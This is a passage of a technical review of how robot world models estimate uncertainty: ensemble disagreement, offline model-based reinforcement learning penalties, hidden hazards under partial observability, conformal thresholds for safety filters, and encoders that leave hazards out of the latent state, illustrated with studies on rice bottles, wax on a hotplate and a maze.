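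*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied ensemble disagreement to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A single recurrent network summarises the last 32 observations, or 0.64 seconds of movement, and five separate output layers each predict the next observation. This takes much less computation than five full networks, but all five predictions depend on the same summary, so any error in it affects them all.

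As the rollouts grew longer, the prediction error increased and the disagreement tracked it closely, while the predicted noise stayed low. This is weaker evidence than a correlation across different states, because errors build up during a rollout, so the step count would track them too.

Li and colleagues also trained policies with different weights on the disagreement penalty. With weights of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model, but under the real dynamics the robot often collided with something or could not walk. With weights of 2 or more, the policies became too cautious. An intermediate weight worked best, and the researchers report that a walking policy trained entirely on recorded data worked on a real robot. The disagreement was therefore useful, but only when the penalty weight was between 0.5 and 2.

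### Do penalties work for the stated reason?

If an uncertainty penalty works by keeping the policy away from the model's errors, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of training unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero. The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, with learned and true dynamics.

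| Robot | Medium data | Mixed data | Medium and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

On five of the nine datasets, the perfect model reduced the score by more than 80%. The cause is that these methods use very short rollouts, often of one or five steps, which start from recorded states. To account for what happens later, they train a value function Q, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Each training step moves the estimate towards

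r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy takes there.

Suppose the wheeled robot can reach a far corner of the room only on the last step of a rollout. No rollout continues from the corner, so training never corrects the corner's value but still uses it to update the value of the state before. If the network happens to overestimate the corner's value at 1,000, the error spreads back to earlier states and the policy learns to head for the corner. Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states.

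In one experiment without a penalty, value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. The rewards in the learned model stayed below 10 per step and were no higher than the true rewards, so exploitation of the model could not explain the growth. In a small artificial problem, supplying the correct values for 0.4% of the states used in training fixed the runaway estimates.

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties on these benchmarks mainly help by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where uncertainty is often high, so the penalty discourages the policy from visiting them. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had a linear correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement among several value functions, a more direct sign of these states. Their method, RAVL, uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions and no penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics.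 With true dynamics, it scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

A higher return with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty tracks model error. Such penalties may still be useful, because the learned models in these benchmarks are already accurate over short rollouts, and model errors may matter more elsewhere. In tests with images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model disagreement because it improved performance. Planners such as PETS do not have this problem, because they compare plans by predicted rewards and do not train a value function.

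### Conservative values instead of uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are unreliable and that offline reinforcement learning can do without them. Their method lowers the value function for states and actions that appear in model rollouts and raises it for those in the recorded data. In the simplest case, each update subtracts

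β · (ρ − d) / d_mix

Here ρ is how often a state-action pair occurs in the rollouts, d is how often it occurs in the recordings, and d_mix is how often it occurs in the training mixture. If the mixture is half rollouts and half recordings, a pair equally common in both loses nothing, and a pair that never appears in the recordings loses 2β.

The paper proves that if β is large enough, the policy's estimated value, averaged over starting states, does not exceed its true value. The required β may be quite large, so the designer still has to choose a weight, as with an uncertainty penalty.

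Yu and colleagues compared the largest predicted variance with the true model error on two tasks that require new behaviour, the jumping HalfCheetah and the ant running at an angle. A straight line fitted the relationship poorly. But this measure does not include disagreement between the models, and it could still rank errors well despite the poor linear fit. In Lu and colleagues' tests, its linear correlations with the error were 0.41 to 0.55, but its rank correlations were 0.58 to 0.78.

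COMBO's returns are stronger evidence for the sceptical view. It scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. It also succeeded 98% of the time at closing a door with a robot arm after learning from recordings of doors being opened, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that poor settings were part of the problem. They used an automatic search to choose the uncertainty measure, penalty weight, rollout length and number of models for each of 12 standard datasets. This raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2, slightly above COMBO's 64.1. The best settings were often far from the usual ones, with rollouts of up to 47 steps and penalty weights of up to 39, whereas MOPO had been tested with only 1 and 5 for each.

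However, the search evidently used scores from the true environment, whereas COMBO's designers chose its settings from recorded data alone. When Lu and colleagues used one setting for all 12 datasets and adjusted the penalty weight automatically, the average score was 49.0. Tuned penalties can therefore match conservative values, but a designer who cannot safely test many policies on the real robot may not find the right settings.

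Later results do not clearly favour either approach. Across the same 12 types of data, the scores that Sims and colleagues list average 70.3 for MOPO and 80.0 for MOBILE, which penalise uncertainty, and 66.8 for COMBO and 77.3 for RAVL, which make the values conservative. The scores come from different papers and may involve different versions of the datasets. They also measure return, which can improve because a method avoids the model's errors or because it keeps the values of edge-of-reach states from growing.

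## What happens to uncertainty estimates when part of the world is hidden?

Most of the tests that compared ensemble disagreement with prediction error gave the model the simulated robot's complete state. If the robot's sensors miss something that decides the outcome, all the ensemble members can agree on a forecast that is right on average but far too low in the dangerous cases.

### Bottles that may be full

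Suppose a robot handles opaque bottles, half of them full of rice and half empty. A full bottle always spills when the robot tilts it. Full and empty bottles look the same to the camera, so the best forecast from an image is a spill probability of 0.5. With enough recorded tilts, every ensemble member learns this forecast and their disagreement falls to zero. The forecast is calibrated because half of all tilts cause a spill, but the true probability for a full bottle is 1.

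For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is 0.25 here. If each member trains on its own bootstrap sample of 100 tilts, their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.05, which makes the epistemic part 0.0025, or 1% of the total. With 10,000 tilts, it falls to 0.01%.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) rewards an agent for visiting places where the ensemble members disagree, so that it collects useful data. If an outcome is random, the members all converge on its average and the reward disappears, so the agent does not get stuck watching noise. The prediction error stays high because individual outcomes still differ from the average, and a safety filter that relies on disagreement would not detect it.

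Now suppose the robot moves to a kitchen where 90% of the bottles are full. The ensemble members still agree on a 0.5 chance of a spill, although nine in ten tilts now cause one. The images look like the training images, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag them either. Someone would have to count the spills to notice that the forecast is no longer calibrated.

### The price of keeping the hidden risk

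The uncertainty about a bottle's contents is aleatoric, because more images of closed bottles would not reduce it. Seo and colleagues classify partial observability as aleatoric. Their filter, UNISafe, is designed to ignore this kind of uncertainty, and its uncertainty measure, the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is zero for the bottles. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the omission of aleatoric uncertainty and leave it to future work.

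A designer can keep the aleatoric part, but the filter will then reject more actions. If it stops the robot whenever the predicted noise is high, it will reject every bottle, including the half that are empty. In Seo and colleagues' test with a simulated car, a filter based on the largest predicted variance rejected 22% of safe states and accepted 12% of unsafe ones, compared with 7% and 5% for a filter based on the divergence. On the block-pulling task, the filter that did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty replaced more actions and left more runs unfinished than UNISafe.

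That second filter used the variance of the members' average predictions, which would also be zero for the bottles. Neither task was designed to hide a hazard from the robot. The figures therefore give an idea of how large the drawback of reacting to noise is, but not of how many hidden hazards a filter would catch by doing so.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) trains a policy on recorded data to avoid both kinds of uncertainty. It uses the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. An action scores badly if the ensemble members disagree about it or if they all predict a wide spread of outcomes. Suppose a tilt without a spill is worth 1 and a spill is worth −1. If 10% of the bottles are full, tilting is worth 0.8 on average, but the worst 10% of outcomes are all spills, so they average −1. The robot would leave every bottle alone, including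 the 90% that are empty.

### Why recurrent world models overestimate noise

Keeping the aleatoric part is useful only if the model estimates it correctly. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the recurrent state-space model, a popular type of world model, overestimates it. This model predicts the next latent state, then corrects the prediction when the new image arrives. During training, however, it can use a new image to correct only the current state and cannot revise its estimates of earlier states.

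A model that cannot revise its earlier beliefs attributes its own mistakes to randomness in the world. Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who says there is a hamster in a box, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. The person probably lied, but a learner that cannot revise its first belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, a model that had mistaken a full bottle for an empty one would learn that empty bottles sometimes spill.

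They confirmed this on an artificial system with four state variables and a known noise variance of 0.01, using 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. The model recovered the correct variance when trained with smoothing, which uses later observations to revise earlier states. Under the recurrent model's restriction, the learned variance was much too large, and the learned dynamics were about ten times further from the true ones.

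The overestimate seems to help on standard benchmark tasks, which have almost no randomness. When Becker and Neumann added smoothing to the recurrent model, rewards fell for both agents they tested, PlaNet on six tasks and Dreamer on eight. Their explanation is that the exaggerated noise keeps the model from making overconfident predictions where it has little data, as an epistemic estimate normally would. If so, adding an epistemic estimate should have made up for the loss, but Monte Carlo dropout did not. The experiment is inconclusive, however, because Becker and Neumann suspect that the extra network they needed for smoothing was poorly designed.

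### A Kalman filter for the latent state

They then built a model that can smooth without an extra network, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). It is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

1. An encoder turns each image into a measurement of the latent state and a variance, which expresses how reliable the measurement is.
2. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, also with a variance. It uses Monte Carlo dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty.
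3. The new estimate lies between the prediction and the measurement. It moves towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain, which is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances.
4. During training, a backward pass uses later measurements to revise the earlier estimates. It follows fixed formulas and has no weights to learn.

Suppose the model predicts a position of 1.0 m with a variance of 0.04, and a clear image gives 1.3 m with a variance of 0.01. The gain is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the new estimate is 1.24 m. If something blocks the view and the encoder outputs a variance of 1, the gain is only about 0.04 and the estimate moves to 1.01 m. If no image arrives, the model skips the correction and its uncertainty carries over to the next step.

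On the standard tasks, the VRKN matched the recurrent model, but without dropout it did worse. This fits the idea that a model needs either exaggerated noise or an explicit epistemic estimate. Becker and Neumann then made four of the tasks harder by adding noise to the robot's actions and hiding information in three ways:

- They covered parts of the image with floating discs or sliding walls. The VRKN earned more reward than the recurrent model, especially with the walls, which hide the same area for longer. But training ignored the covered pixels, which requires knowing where they are, and Becker and Neumann grant that this is unrealistic.
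- They supplied only one image every four to eight steps. The VRKN did significantly better, and its lead was larger with action noise than without.
- They kept the images infrequent but supplied readings from the robot's own joints at every step. Both models improved and the VRKN stayed ahead.

In one task the robot has to catch a ball in a cup. The recurrent model often failed to reconstruct the ball's position even when the ball was partly visible, while the VRKN succeeded. But the VRKN's reward was only slightly higher, so a much better estimate of the state does not guarantee much better behaviour. None of these tests measured accidents.

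*KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024), a later model, made this kind of smoothing much faster by processing all the steps of a sequence in parallel. With noise in both the observations and the actions, KalMamba almost matched the VRKN, and both clearly beat the recurrent model. On ordinary image tasks, KalMamba was slightly worse than both other models. When the training sequences grew from 32 to 256 steps, KalMamba improved a little while the other two got worse. The experiments covered four tasks, and Becker and colleagues describe them as small in scale.

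A better filter helps the robot use the evidence it has received. If the robot felt the weight of a bottle while picking it up, the latent state should still encode that weight when the robot tilts the bottle. But if no sensor registered the weight, the correct forecast remains 0.5.

### Paying for another look

The robot may also be able to collect the missing information. Suppose the penalty is 1 for refusing an empty bottle, 20 for a spill, and 0.1 for weighing a bottle first. If half the bottles are full, the average penalty per bottle is 10 if the robot tilts them all, 0.5 if it refuses them all, and 0.1 if it weighs each one and tilts only the empty ones.

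In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents can learn to gather more information when they are uncertain. In their task, an agent receives noisy readings and has to decide whether the underlying average is above or below zero. It can keep taking readings for up to 1,000 steps, but each one reduces its reward. An agent with a Kalman filter in its memory learned to take more readings when they were noisier or when the average was close to zero. It received as much reward as an agent that was given the exact statistical estimate and its uncertainty. Agents with other kinds of memory tended to decide too early.

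When Luis and colleagues made the readings noisier than any in training, the Kalman agent still outperformed the other agents with memory, but it no longer matched the agent with the exact estimate. The task also had no dangerous actions, so it didn't test situations where gathering information is itself risky, such as when a robot has to tilt a bottle slightly to find out what is inside and could spill it.

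### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied hidden hazards on a real robot arm and distinguished two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating a safety constraint. In a prediction gap, the observations reveal a violation once it happens, but not that it is coming.

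Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72 °C, but an ordinary camera shows only whether it has visibly melted. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on ordinary images plus infrared ones, which show the temperature. Both models learned from 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. For each model, they trained a safety filter with a safety value and a fallback policy, as in UNISafe but without an uncertainty term. The policy under test left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax got too hot.

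In 20 trials, the filter with infrared images lifted the pan every time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of the trials. The camera-only filter often intervened early enough. On average, the brightness of the wax in the infrared image was 0.59 when it intervened, below the limit of 0.75. But the fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was.

The world model's predictions suggest why. On held-out recordings, the camera-only model falsely predicted overheating in 15% of the sequences, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared images. In one example, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. If the model predicts as much danger from lifting the pan as from waiting, training does not steer the fallback policy toward lifting it.

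A stranger version of this failure occurred in a simulation where a vehicle starts in a hot area and has to leave before it overheats. An ordinary camera shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The camera-only fallback policy stopped inside the hot area, so no sign of overheating was visible while the vehicle kept getting hotter. With infrared images, the fallback policy accelerated out of the area.

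For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The camera could detect spilled rice but not the bottle's contents, while a touch sensor on the gripper responded to the bottle's weight. The world models learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. Before each movement, each model predicted the result of the next 16 actions (an action chunk), and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill.

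Kim and colleagues then let the arm tilt a full bottle 50 times without a filter. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill. With the touch sensor, this happened only once. Kim and colleagues call the camera-only forecasts miscalibrated, but runs that all ended in a spill cannot establish that, because even a calibrated forecaster gives a low probability to some events that happen. Still, a filter that used the camera-only forecasts with a 20% cut-off would have missed most of the spills.

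These experiments did not measure ensemble disagreement. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a driving simulator, using a recurrent state-space model whose latent state encoded obstacles at first but gradually lost them during a rollout. A classifier reading the latent state distinguished scenes with and without an obstacle with an AUC of 0.85 while images were arriving and 0.71 after 15 predicted steps. The disagreement among five prediction networks had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, where 0.5 is chance. When the car was not given the obstacles' coordinates, it avoided none of them.

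The near-chance score matters because the networks stopped predicting the obstacle without disagreeing any more than they did on an empty road. If the model had predicted obstacles well, the score would have been harmless, since disagreement is not meant to detect them. The evidence comes from a single trained model. Kwon and colleagues also note that they trained the classifier only on latent states corrected by images, so part of its decline may come from applying it to predicted states.

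### Measuring what a sensor reveals

A designer would like to find such gaps before the robot spills or burns anything. Kim and colleagues propose to measure how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y, which is either safe or unsafe:

share of uncertainty removed = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The numerator is the mutual information between X and Y. If Y is whether tilting a bottle will cause a spill, and half the bottles are full, H(Y) is 1 bit. A camera image of a closed bottle removes none of this uncertainty, so its share is 0, while a perfect scale removes all of it and has a share of 1. A scale that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so its share is 0.53.

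To estimate the share, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the current safety label from the world model's encoding of the observation. They corrected its confidence with temperature scaling and used its average loss on held-out data in place of H(Y|X). Apart from sampling error, this loss is at least as high as H(Y|X), so the method can only underestimate the share. A low estimate can mean that the information is missing or that the classifier did not extract it.

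| Sensor | Wax: share removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.22 | 87.0% | 0.96 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 96.9% | 0.22 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.85 | 97.9% | 0.97 | 99.5% |

For the wax, the gap is much clearer in the share than in accuracy. The camera's 87% accuracy looks respectable because most of the recorded states were safe, so a classifier can be right most of the time while missing many unsafe ones. The wax figures rest on little data, though, since Kim and colleagues used 40 recordings and held out a tenth of them for evaluation.

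For the rice, the camera scores 0.96 because spilled rice is visible. The measure concerns the current state, so it detects estimation gaps but not prediction gaps. To look for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues compared predicted with actual safety labels over 16-step rollouts. The overall F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost the same with the camera alone (0.988) as with the touch sensor (0.991), presumably because the outcome was easy to predict in most of the recordings. The gap appeared only where the two models' predictions differed, and in those cases the model with the touch sensor was right 75% of the time. A designer with just the camera-only model would see the 0.988 but could not make this comparison.

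### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

Putting a second sensor on every robot would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues trained a third world model for the wax task. This model received only ordinary camera images but had to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image. The robot then needs the infrared camera only while it collects training data.

The filter based on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's encoding of the images contained no more information about the current temperature than before, with a share of 0.15. But its 16-step predictions improved, with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the camera-only model and 0.99 for the model that received infrared images. Apparently the model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, even though it could not determine how hot the wax was.

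The extra training fixed the fallback action, but the timing of the intervention remained poor. The filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), while the filter with infrared images intervened later, at 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07).

This was enough for the wax because lifting the pan is safe at any temperature, but the right action for the bottle depends on its contents. Training the camera-only model to predict the touch sensor's readings might teach it that heavy bottles spill, but the image would still not show which bottles are heavy.

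### A threshold set on recorded spills

For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and set a conformal threshold, a cut-off chosen from the 50 recorded spills to limit missed spills. They allowed a miss rate of 12%, so the cut-off was the sixth lowest spill probability predicted for those spills. They then tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| World model | Threshold | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
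|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Each filter let the arm pour 14% of the full bottles (7 of 50), close to the permitted 12%. But because the camera-only filter lacked information, it had to stop the arm at a predicted risk of just 2% to keep misses this low, so it refused 82% of the empty bottles.

The difference between 14% and 18% is only two bottles and could easily be chance. A filter that ignored the bottle and refused 84% of attempts at random would have done about as well. The threshold therefore made the camera-only filter safer by making it refuse nearly every attempt. The filter could tell full bottles from empty ones only when it had the touch sensor.

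This test was unusually favorable to the guarantee. The same policy tilted the same kind of bottle in both the calibration and the test runs, and each run ended as soon as the filter intervened, so the filter could not lead the arm into new situations. Because the limit applies only to full bottles, it would still hold in a kitchen where 90% of the bottles are full, as long as the bottles and the movements stayed the same. But at a miss rate of 14%, the expected number of spills per 100 bottles would rise from 7 to about 13, because more of the bottles would be full.

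## What if the model's internal representation leaves out the hazard?

A robot with a world model can miss a hazard in two ways. Its sensors may never register the hazard, as when Kim and colleagues filmed wax with an ordinary camera, which doesn't record temperature. Or the encoder, the network that compresses observations into the latent state, may discard what the sensors registered. A better encoder can fix only the second problem. It could preserve a chair that appears in the camera image but is missing from the latent state, but no encoder can recover a person behind a cabinet if the image is the same whether or not the person is there.

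### Why an encoder drops what the camera shows

An encoder keeps the information that lowers its training loss, which may not include the hazards. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that learn to predict their own next latent state without reconstructing the image. An extra loss term keeps the latent states spread out. Without it, the encoder could predict perfectly by mapping every image to the same point.

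Suppose part of a system is unstable, like a pole tipping over, and the rest is stable and does not depend on the pole. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its next latent state without error, and its latent states can be as spread out as the extra loss term requires. Both losses are then at their minimum, but a controller that uses this latent state cannot detect that the pole is falling.

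Toso and colleagues' remedy is to have the model also infer the actions the robot took during a short sequence from the latent states at its start and end. For linear systems, they prove that an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction keeps everything the actions can influence within that sequence. The proof does not cover obstacles the robot cannot move.

### One latent state, one decision

Mootz and colleagues observe that a filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action must make the same decision whenever both are the same. If two situations share a latent state, but an action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them. This holds for any score computed from the latent state and the action, including a safety value or the disagreement of an ensemble. Calibration does not help, because moving the threshold changes both decisions together.

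In recorded data, two latent states are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar ones into 100 clusters. They also divide the actions into nine bins, and call each combination of a cluster and a bin a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions and no hazards, another holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe actions and 20 hazards. The overlap is (30 + 10)/100 = 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it is to accept no recorded hazard:

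1. To accept no recorded hazard, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one.
2. Refusing a cell means refusing all the safe actions in it.
3. The safe actions in those cells are, by definition, the overlap.

A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the planner's latent state in the maze, it was 97–100% with 50 clusters instead of 100, and 84–86% with 200. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it is not a lower limit for a filter that reads the exact latent state or accepts a few hazards.

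### A block in the maze

The planner steers a ball through a maze that contains one randomly placed block. The encoder receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block.

Mootz and colleagues compared three places where the labels "safe" and "hazard" can enter training. In the first design, the world model learns without labels, and a classifier learns to predict hazards from its latent state. In the second, the world model is also trained to predict the labels. In the third, the world model is the same as in the first, but the filter uses the latent state of a separate safety encoder trained on the labels. All three filters used a conformal threshold for a 2% miss rate, and the same planner proposed the actions.

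| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

(Goals reached counts only the 109 of 150 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. A block hazard is one that would have been safe without the block.)

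To test whether each latent state encoded the block's position, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. With the planner's latent state, the filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. With the safety encoder, it decided correctly in both scenes of 86% of the pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter got right with the planner's latent state from 0% to only 10%.

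The planner's world model left the block out of its internal representation, even though it had been trained with Toso and colleagues' remedy. This is consistent with their proof, because no push on the ball can move the block.

The missing block does not explain all the difference in refusals, however. How easily a classifier can use the information it receives evidently matters too. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position, compared with 16% with the safety encoder. It refused 56% when it received only the ball's position and velocity, compared with 30% with the planner's latent state, although neither input distinguished the block's positions.

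The designs also differed in more than their use of labels. The safety encoder used a different type of network with a much smaller latent state, and it learned to predict braking time as well as hazards. The paper reports one training run of the joint design, with one weight on the safety labels, so a larger weight might have preserved the block.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but the ball ended up touching a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. The safety encoder cut wall contacts to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The filter on the planner's latent state cut them to 1% and 3%, slightly fewer overall, but it left the ball stranded in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. These results come from one environment and one world model, with thresholds calibrated on random actions.

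### Other encoders trained for safety

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, found a less favourable trade-off. They compared leaving image encoders trained for other purposes unchanged with training them further as part of the safety filter. Further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but an encoder that retains more about hazards can still produce an overcautious filter. On a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal among hazards, further training led to fewer successes with five of the six encoders. With one of these five, violations fell from 49 to 31 per episode and the success rate fell from 44% to 26%, while the unfiltered policy always reached the goal.

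Safety information can also go to the policy itself. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to predict how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent receives this prediction as a set of probabilities alongside its usual input. On four simulated tasks, agents with the extra input learned faster and had fewer safety violations during training.

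### A 2% guarantee and a 15% miss rate

The most important result for calibration is in the table's first row. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% limit, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The conformal guarantee held on average but did not protect against the hazard that the latent state left out.

Block hazards can have made up at most about 12% of the total, because the average miss rate was 1.8%. If they made up 10%, the filter missed about 0.3% of the other hazards, and averaging in these easy cases hid the failure. If the same robot moved to a maze where the block caused half of all hazards, its overall miss rate would rise to about 8% even if nothing else changed.

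The same thing happens outside robotics. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), predictions calibrated to be right 90% of the time were right for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 and over, who had the highest risk. Calibrating each group separately brought both to 90%, but the model then had to pass 71% of the older group's cases to a clinician, up from 59%.

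### What group-wise calibration needs

To set a separate limit on missed block hazards, the designer first has to know that blocks matter and label which recorded hazards they caused. In a simulator, the designer can remove the block and rerun the action to see whether the hazard still occurs, but on a real robot someone would have to judge each case.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) also points out that each group needs a minimum number of examples, so a 2% limit requires at least 49 recorded block hazards. If one hazard in ten involves the block, about 490 hazards must be collected. The maze study calibrated on 598, which would include about 60 block hazards. The threshold for this group would then be the lowest of the 60 scores, so a single unusual recording could determine it.

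The robot also doesn't know in advance which group a hazard belongs to, because that depends on what the action would hit. A simple solution is to calculate a threshold for each group and use the lowest, which keeps the miss rate within the limit for all of them. More refined methods adjust the threshold to the case. The method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) guarantees coverage for groups that the designer names in advance, even if they overlap, but the input must show which groups a case belongs to. That would work for doorways marked on a map. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) also allows groups that depend on the outcome, as block hazards do. Its guarantee is approximate, and the error shrinks as the number of examples per group grows.

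If nobody can name the groups, the designer can protect every group above a certain size by tightening the overall limit. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 2% in any group that makes up at least 10% of hazards, the overall miss rate must be at most 2% × 10% = 0.2%. Then even if every miss fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 2%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument and proves that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data.

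In the maze, at a limit of 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent state refused 67% of safe actions, compared with 28% for the safety encoder. As with the opaque bottles, the missing information led to more false alarms.

### Margins for what the encoder leaves out

Some researchers try to prove that a filter is safe instead of calibrating it on examples. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, apply a barrier function φ, which limits how fast safety may fall, to the latent state. If the latent model were exact, φ would never become negative. With model errors, it can fall as far as

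−Lγ/α

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is how steeply φ can change, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. The system is safe if no unsafe situation shares a latent state with any point where φ is above this value. An encoder that leaves out a hazard can violate this condition even when γ is zero.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for this case. Let h be the true safety of a situation, negative when it is unsafe. For each latent state, they choose one reference situation and define the defect D as the furthest that h can drop below its value there, among all reachable situations with the same latent state. If φ is no higher than h at the reference situation, then

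h ≥ φ − D

In one example, the encoder keeps one coordinate, x₁ = 0.5, and drops another, x₂, which can be as high as 0.8. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, while the barrier uses only x₁, so φ = 1 − x₁ = 0.5. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the dropped coordinate can put h at most D = 0.4 below φ, so h is at least 0.1 and the system is safe.

If x₂ can grow without limit, D is infinite and no function of the latent state can certify safety. The latent model may still predict x₁ perfectly, so monitoring its prediction errors would not reveal the hazard. The paper illustrates this with a cart that balances a pole on a track and an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. In two simulated runs, the latent states and actions were identical throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

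The researchers then trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole. One encoder in each pair had an extra training loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The extra loss cut the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge. With the estimated margins, the theorem could certify some region as safe for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that could be evaluated. The latent model's error did not indicate which encoders were better, and was slightly larger on average for those with the extra loss.

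These are estimates from samples, so they do not certify any encoder. Nearly all the encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment shows a difference in what could be proved about the encoders, not in how often accidents happened. Calculating the defect requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have. Calculating the overlap requires only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe, but it cannot reveal a hazard that never occurred in the recordings.

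## Does disagreement predict crashes and other failures?

Ensemble disagreement can make a robot safer only if it rises early enough before a failure for the robot to react. Researchers have tested this by counting crashes, cars that leave the road and tasks that a robot arm fails to complete. In simulated driving, disagreement predicted most failures up to three seconds ahead. In a navigation task with moving obstacles, a penalty on disagreement did not reduce collisions and may have increased them. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the robot fails in unfamiliar or familiar situations.

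### Slowing down or steering away

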